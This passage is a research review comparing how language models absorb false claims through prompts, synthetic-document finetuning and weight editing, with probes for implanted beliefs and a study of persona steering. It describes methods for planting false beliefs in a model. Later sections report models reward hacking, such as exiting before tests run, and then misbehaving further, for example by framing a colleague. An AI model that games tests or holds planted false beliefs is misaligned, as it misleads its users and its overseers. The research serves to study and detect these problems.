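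They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether they would say various statements, after a prompt with up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona, such as a narcissist. The proposed formula for the log odds of answering as the persona would is

log odds = b + γ·N^(1−α) + a·m

Here b is the log odds with no examples and no steering. N is the number of examples, and m is the strength of the steering. The numbers a, γ and α describe how a particular model responds to a particular persona.

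By Bayes' rule, N independent examples of equal weight would raise the log odds in proportion to N. In earlier experiments, each extra example added less than the one before, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply N by N^(−α), which gives N^(1−α). For steering, they assume that a persona corresponds to a direction in the activations, and that its log odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along that direction. Pushing the activations further in that direction then adds a·m to the log odds, whatever the prompt contains.

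As an invented example, let b be −4, γ be 1 and α be 0.5, so that N examples add √N, and let the steering add 1:

| Examples | Log odds without steering | Probability | Log odds with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.00 | 0.12 | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 12 | −0.54 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 36 | 2.00 | 0.88 | 3.00 | 0.95 |

The steering has the same effect on the log odds in every row, but it changes the more likely answer only in the middle row, where the log odds were already close to zero. The tipping point is 16 examples without steering and 9 with it. A model can therefore seem to change suddenly even though the influence on it has grown smoothly.

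If the same held for facts, steering that added 0.4 in Sydney's favor would change the top answer after the mild assertion about Australia's capital, because that assertion left Canberra ahead by only 0.32. This is an extrapolation, since Bigelow's team studied personas.

The formula predicts behavior well within those experiments. For each model and persona, the researchers fitted the four numbers to results from some steering strengths and predicted the results for others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities. For predictions of the tipping point, the correlations were 0.91 to 0.97. However, most of the strengths they held out lay between strengths they had used for fitting, and the personas were the same. Very strong steering broke the pattern and drove the probabilities towards 50%. In another model, phi-4-mini, steering had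 no clear effect.

A good fit doesn't show that the network carries out Bayesian updating. Bigelow and colleagues describe examples as evidence and steering as a change to the prior, but their formula would fit equally well if they treated steering as a fixed amount of extra evidence. They also fitted the formula to averages over 100 prompts, which could hide irregular responses to individual prompts. They leave open how a network might perform the updates.

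Two other results suggest that prompts and steering work differently inside the network. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared a model's activations with and without a prompt that called for sycophantic replies. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at each token it affects. Lampinen's team found that a steering vector's effect can reverse depending on the conversation. With an empty prompt, their vector made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "No" more likely. This is a different vector in a different model, but it shows that steering's effect can vary with the prompt.

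The "belief" in Bigelow's formula is about which persona the conversation calls for, so the formula could perfectly fit a simulator with no views of its own. Researchers could test whether it also describes how models respond to assertions by replacing the example answers with factual claims from sources of known reliability. If γ rose with the reliability of the source, that would be evidence that the model was evaluating the claims and not just continuing a pattern.

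## Comparing statements in the prompt with changes made by training

A false claim can reach a model through its prompt or through further training. A claim in the prompt stops having an effect once it is removed, but training changes the model's weights, so a claim learned in training can influence any later conversation, even if the prompt never mentions it.

A model also processes a claim in a prompt together with its wording, its stated source and the surrounding text, so a later sentence can change how the model interprets the claim. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and adds that their little brother said so, the model processes both remarks together. A model that learned to answer "Sydney" in training usually has no such text to reinterpret, and nothing in its prompt shows whether the idea came from an encyclopedia, a novel or an experiment. In this respect,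 its weights resemble an AGM belief set, which contains beliefs but not the reasons for them.

### Implanting 24 false facts

The most detailed comparison of the two routes comes from Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*. They implanted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. The facts had four levels of plausibility:

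| Level | Example of a false claim |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance |

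For each claim, the researchers wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. They then tried three ways of getting the model to accept it:

- **Prompting.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and made each as convincing as it could. The researchers used whichever one worked best in a preliminary test.
- **Direct weight editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changes the weights that link a subject to an attribute, for example so that "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers broke each description into single-sentence claims for it.
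- **Synthetic document finetuning.** A language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that all treated the claim as true. The researchers finetuned Llama on these and on 40,000 ordinary web pages.

Belief depth measures how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in its original training. It has three parts: whether the model uses the claim in related tasks (generality), whether it keeps the claim when challenged (robustness), and whether its activations represent the claim the way they represent true statements.

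To test generality, the researchers set tasks that depended on the claim without asking about it. For the claim about cakes, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial kitchen and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue against the claim for four turns.

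| Test | Best system prompt | Synthetic document finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the claim in practical tasks | Usually, except for egregious claims | Usually, except for egregious claims |
| Keeps the claim when challenged | Often gives it up | Usually keeps it, except for some egregious claims |
| Ordinary truth probe scores the claim as true | Usually, except for the most egregious claims | Usually, except for the most egregious claims |
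| Stricter probe detects that the claim is false | Yes | Yes, except for the most plausible events |

Direct weight editing did badly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a story but not the rest. One false story was that traders unconsciously set prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include psychology, both the prompted and the finetuned model recommended it and cited the invented research. The edited model gave general arguments for each side and didn't mention the research. AlphaEdit, the editing method, needs short subjects and attributes, so the researchers had to either leave out the context that connected the claims or include so much that the edits became imprecise.

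The success rates for events after the training data ended are less impressive than they look. The true events were often surprising, so even the unmodified model tended to favor the false versions. In all categories, the researchers also discarded answers that the judging model labeled ambiguous.

### Why prompted claims spread but gave way

A model can use a claim in many tasks when the claim is in its prompt, because it can reason from that text. But the old fact it learned in training is still in its weights. An instruction to scrutinize the claim changes the task from using it to judging it, and the model can then draw on what it learned in training. GPT-5.5 did the same when Jeripity Venkata told it to use its own knowledge instead of the document.

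Slocum's team also explicitly told a model to pretend that a false description was true. The model scored well on ordinary questions and badly when told to scrutinize its reasoning. The persuasive prompts produced a similar pattern, which suggests that the model may have treated them partly as instructions to pretend.

But giving up a prompted claim may be the right response. A system prompt is one unsupported source, so someone who trusted it a little should trust it less after hearing a good argument against it. The finetuned model was trained on 40,000 documents, or about 20 million tokens, so the two models were given the same claims but different amounts of apparent evidence. The warning about false finetuning was also easier for the prompted model to use, because it could identify an obvious candidate in its prompt, while the finetuned model had to work out which of its many beliefs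 the warning referred to.

Activations distinguish prompting from training less clearly than behavior does. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the prompted model in some sense knows the claims are false, but the ordinary probe, trained on general knowledge, scored both prompted and trained-in claims as true. Only the stricter probe identified the prompted claims as false. For that test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to find any direction that separated true from false, including among the implanted facts. These probes also identified most of the trained-in falsehoods, but missed all of those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

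Detection doesn't prove disbelief either. One probe relied partly on signals of how normal a text was, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may have detected this difference in wording.

### Claims that contradict basic knowledge

A model finetuned to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems. But when researchers asked it to criticize a text that stated the law, it could identify the law as false. The model had learned a great deal in its original training that depends on the inverse square law, and finetuning didn't remove all of it. That knowledge is relevant when the model is asked for criticism, whereas solving a physics problem may require only the formula.

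The results across all 24 facts fit this explanation. The probability that the unmodified model gave to the false option predicted how well finetuning would work, accounting for about 60% of the variation on most measures. The model usually came to believe plausible claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while its belief in egregious ones kept increasing with more documents. For one egregious claim, the rate of belief was 80% after training once on 40,000 documents but 50% after training repeatedly on 2,000, although the total amount of training was the same.

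When a model had already been finetuned on an egregious claim, stating the claim in its system prompt made the model accept it less often. The prompt may have drawn attention to the claim and so to what was wrong with it.

Reasoning can have the same effect. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes models trained on implausible facts, such as that Japan's official language is Swedish. In some cases, a model gave the new answer when it replied directly, but when it reasoned first, it recalled the new fact, called it "fictional" and went back to what it had originally learned. *CRANE* (2026) reports similar conflicts in reasoning models that handle images. It also found that edits deep enough to generalize destroyed the models' usual reasoning format.

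Slocum's team, however, found that reasoning made little difference. They implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens. No method of lengthening its reasoning consistently weakened its belief, and it changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. In one case it noted that baking at 350°F was common advice, then settled on 450°F anyway. Two of the six facts were egregious, so plausibility alone doesn't explain the difference. The synthetic documents also gave the model a supporting story, which a bare statement about Swedish lacks.

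### What training ignores

Information about a source can change how much a model trusts a claim in a prompt, but it made little difference when Slocum and colleagues finetuned models on false documents. They rewrote the documents to quote famous institutions, invented ones or none, and the resulting beliefs were about equally strong. They also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. This weakened only the egregious beliefs, even though the models could easily recognize the documents as false when asked.

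One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained a model on conversations whose system prompt told it to pretend that the false description was true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that training changed how the model played a role without changing its ordinary answers.

Finetuning can also leave traces. Without precautions, the models brought up the implanted subject in unrelated conversations, and some could say what they had recently learned. Mixing in ordinary web pages and starting each synthetic document with a special marker greatly reduced both effects. Even so, models often revealed the implanted belief when asked whether they held any surprising ones.

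### Breadth of inference and persistence

Training may not always teach a claim more thoroughly than a prompt does, despite what Slocum's results might suggest. In a controlled study from earlier in 2025, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information either in its prompt or through finetuning, then tested what it could infer.

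The tests used invented facts so that the model couldn't have learned the answers earlier. In one test, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. In another, it learned that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and had to infer that all troff are yomp. A larger test used 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects, with made-up words in place of the real ones.

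The largest gap between prompting and finetuning appeared on an existing set of descriptions of fictional celebrities. Each sentence gave a name and then a description, such as the title of a film the person had directed, and the model had to pick the name that matched a description. With the whole set in its prompt, it was right nearly every time. After finetuning, its accuracy was close to zero, because it always picked names that had come at the end of a training sentence. Prompting also did better than finetuning on the other reversals and on the syllogisms, but by less. Neither method helped much when the only fact the articles gave about a category was the larger category it belonged to.

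In the larger test, finetuning did produce some correct reversals, perhaps because related facts in other articles supported the same answer. The model handled very long inputs poorly, so the researchers put only an eighth of the documents from the largest sets in the prompt.

Lampinen's team measured how many conclusions a model could draw from new, unchallenged facts that conflicted with nothing it had already learned. The robustness tests in Slocum's study measured whether a model kept a claim under pressure. A prompt can do better than training on the first measure and worse on the second, because a model can reason from a premise that it would drop if questioned.

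Slocum found that beliefs added by finetuning spread to related tasks, which seems to contradict Lampinen's result. The difference probably comes from the training text. Lampinen's team trained on the facts themselves, while Slocum's 40,000 documents spelled out causes, applications and consequences. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases of one description, direct questions gave much the same results, but the belief spread far less to related tasks.

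Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training facts in its prompt and write out what followed from them, then added those inferences to the training text. Finetuning on this larger set often did better than giving the model the facts in its prompt. A model can work out the consequences of a prompt when it needs them, but training seems to require that a person or another model work out many of them beforehand.

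### Learned facts that some questions fail to retrieve

Even a fact that a model has learned perfectly may be available only through certain wordings. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained small models in two stages. In the first, one copy of a model saw the capitals of invented countries only in statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and commands. In the second stage, both copies learned new capitals from statements alone. These are results for the base model Pythia-410M:

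| How the prompt asked for a new capital | First stage used statements only | First stage used five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |

Both copies had the same training on the new facts, so the difference must come from the first stage. Weak learning doesn't explain the first copy's failures, because four times as much training on the new facts left its accuracy on the last form at zero. The earlier facts didn't have to be true, since accuracy on the last two forms still averaged 68% when the first stage paired countries with the wrong capitals.

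Jang and colleagues traced the failure to the activations just before the answer. Replacing those activations in the last form with the ones from "The capital of X is" raised accuracy from zero to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the ordinary statement from 99.7% to 2.3%. Activations from a question about a different country worked almost as well, so the activations carried information about how to answer rather than the answer itself.

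The effect also appeared in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but less strongly, with 60% accuracy on the last form before any intervention. Large assistants have seen questions in many forms, so the effect may be much weaker in them. Still, a model that fails to repeat a claim it was trained on may have learned the claim but be unable to retrieve it from that particular question. Putting the claim in the prompt avoids this problem because the model can read it directly.

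### Edited models and exact Bayesian answers

In the experiment that accompanied their objections to model editing, Hase and colleagues calculated how far each belief should have moved, which neither Slocum nor Lampinen did. To do this, they built an artificial world. They took people, places and other subjects from the database Wikidata and defined how some facts depended on others. For example, where people studied affected their likely occupation. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world and trained an 83-million-parameter model on them from scratch. The model learned over 90% of the 100,000 facts.

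They also fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. It estimated where someone had studied by counting how often each school appeared with that person's name, and it treated an edit as a large number of new sightings. It then calculated the probability of an occupation as

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) · P(school)

with the sum running over all schools. Like Jeffrey's rule, this passes a change in one belief on to another. Suppose 70% of people from school A and 10% from school B become architects. If the model is 95% sure that someone attended A and otherwise favors B, the probability that this person is an architect is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.67. If an edit makes it 95% sure of B, the probability should fall to 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.70, or 0.13.

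The researchers edited the language model by finetuning a small set of added weights on the new sentence. Some edits should have changed the most likely answer about a dependent fact, such as the person's occupation. These are the results for those cases:

| Agreement with the Bayesian model's top answer | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| The fact that depends on it | 97% | 1% |
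| The same kind of fact about another subject | 91% | 90% |
| The dependent fact about another subject | 98% | 98% |

The edits therefore changed the target and didn't affect other subjects, but they almost never produced the right consequence. The average error in the probability of the dependent fact rose from 0.34 to 0.59. In one example, the researchers changed where the writer Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation in this world from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new school but didn't infer the new occupation. It also didn't accept a sentence stating that the new claim about her school was true.

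This is strong evidence that training on one sentence can change an answer without revising related beliefs, at least in this model. It doesn't show that larger models would fail as badly, because this small model had never learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean, and its probabilities were incoherent before the edits. Hase and colleagues didn't test putting the new facts in a prompt, or training on documents that spelled out the consequences.

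Tests on ordinary language models show a similar but less extreme gap. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found that edits often changed the direct answer but not answers that required several steps of reasoning. False facts in the prompt generally held up better across different wordings, while changes to the weights interfered more with unrelated knowledge.

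### Whether a trained-in belief is also a role

A model could pass all of Slocum's tests without believing the implanted claim, because training might have taught it to play a character who believes the claim and defends it in arguments. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers trying to establish what a model believes face much the same problems with finetuned models as with ordinary ones.

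The training on pretense is evidence against the simplest version of this objection, because that model stopped showing the belief once the instruction to pretend was gone, whereas the models finetuned on documents kept theirs without one. But a model that played a role in every context would also keep showing the belief. The results from the stricter probe give the objection some support, because the probe relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical situations. A harder behavioral test would give the model a reason to stop pretending, for instance by asking for advice that would harm the user if the implanted claim were false.

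Prompted claims sometimes behave more like beliefs than Slocum's results suggest. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. They found it very hard to make Gemini drop this identity without strong contrary evidence or something close to a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to defeat a model's training. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. In far-fetched scenarios, such as one about a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, Gemini almost always returned to its real identity when told it could stop role-playing. Plausibility therefore seems to affect how firmly a model holds a claim, whether the claim comes from a prompt or from training.

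A trained-in belief may also have less influence than a model's answers suggest. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models finetuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The models' attitudes changed when they were asked directly about these subjects, but not in practical tasks or on loosely related questions. The documents were written to shift attitudes rather than implant one specific fact, which may explain part of the difference from Slocum's results.

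*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns next. It studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a shortcut, such as making a program exit before the tests run. Models that learn such shortcuts can start misbehaving in other ways, for example by framing a colleague. Earlier research had found that training with a prompt that describes the shortcuts as acceptable could prevent this other misbehavior.

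Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection by training a belief into the model. They finetuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents in which reward hacking helps developers find and fix weaknesses. The model expressed this view when asked directly, defended it in debates and judged its own shortcuts more favorably. They then trained it on coding problems that it could pass only by cheating.

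Models trained with the prompt misbehaved about as little as models that never learned to cheat. Finetuning on the documents did not reduce misbehavior. Models finetuned on them scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misbehavior score, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat with neither the prompt nor the documents. However, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical views did make the model adopt those views after it learned to cheat. The researchers therefore suggest that synthetic documents can create a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the association between cheating and bad behavior.

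The result concerns a judgment about what is acceptable, so it may not apply to beliefs about cakes or concrete. The documents also made the model misbehave more on one of the tests before it had learned to cheat. The comparison also favored the prompt, which was present throughout the coding practice, while the finetuned model had to retrieve the relevant view without a cue. Jang's results show that a model can learn something and still fail to retrieve it when the wording changes, so the belief may have had little influence while the model wrote code.
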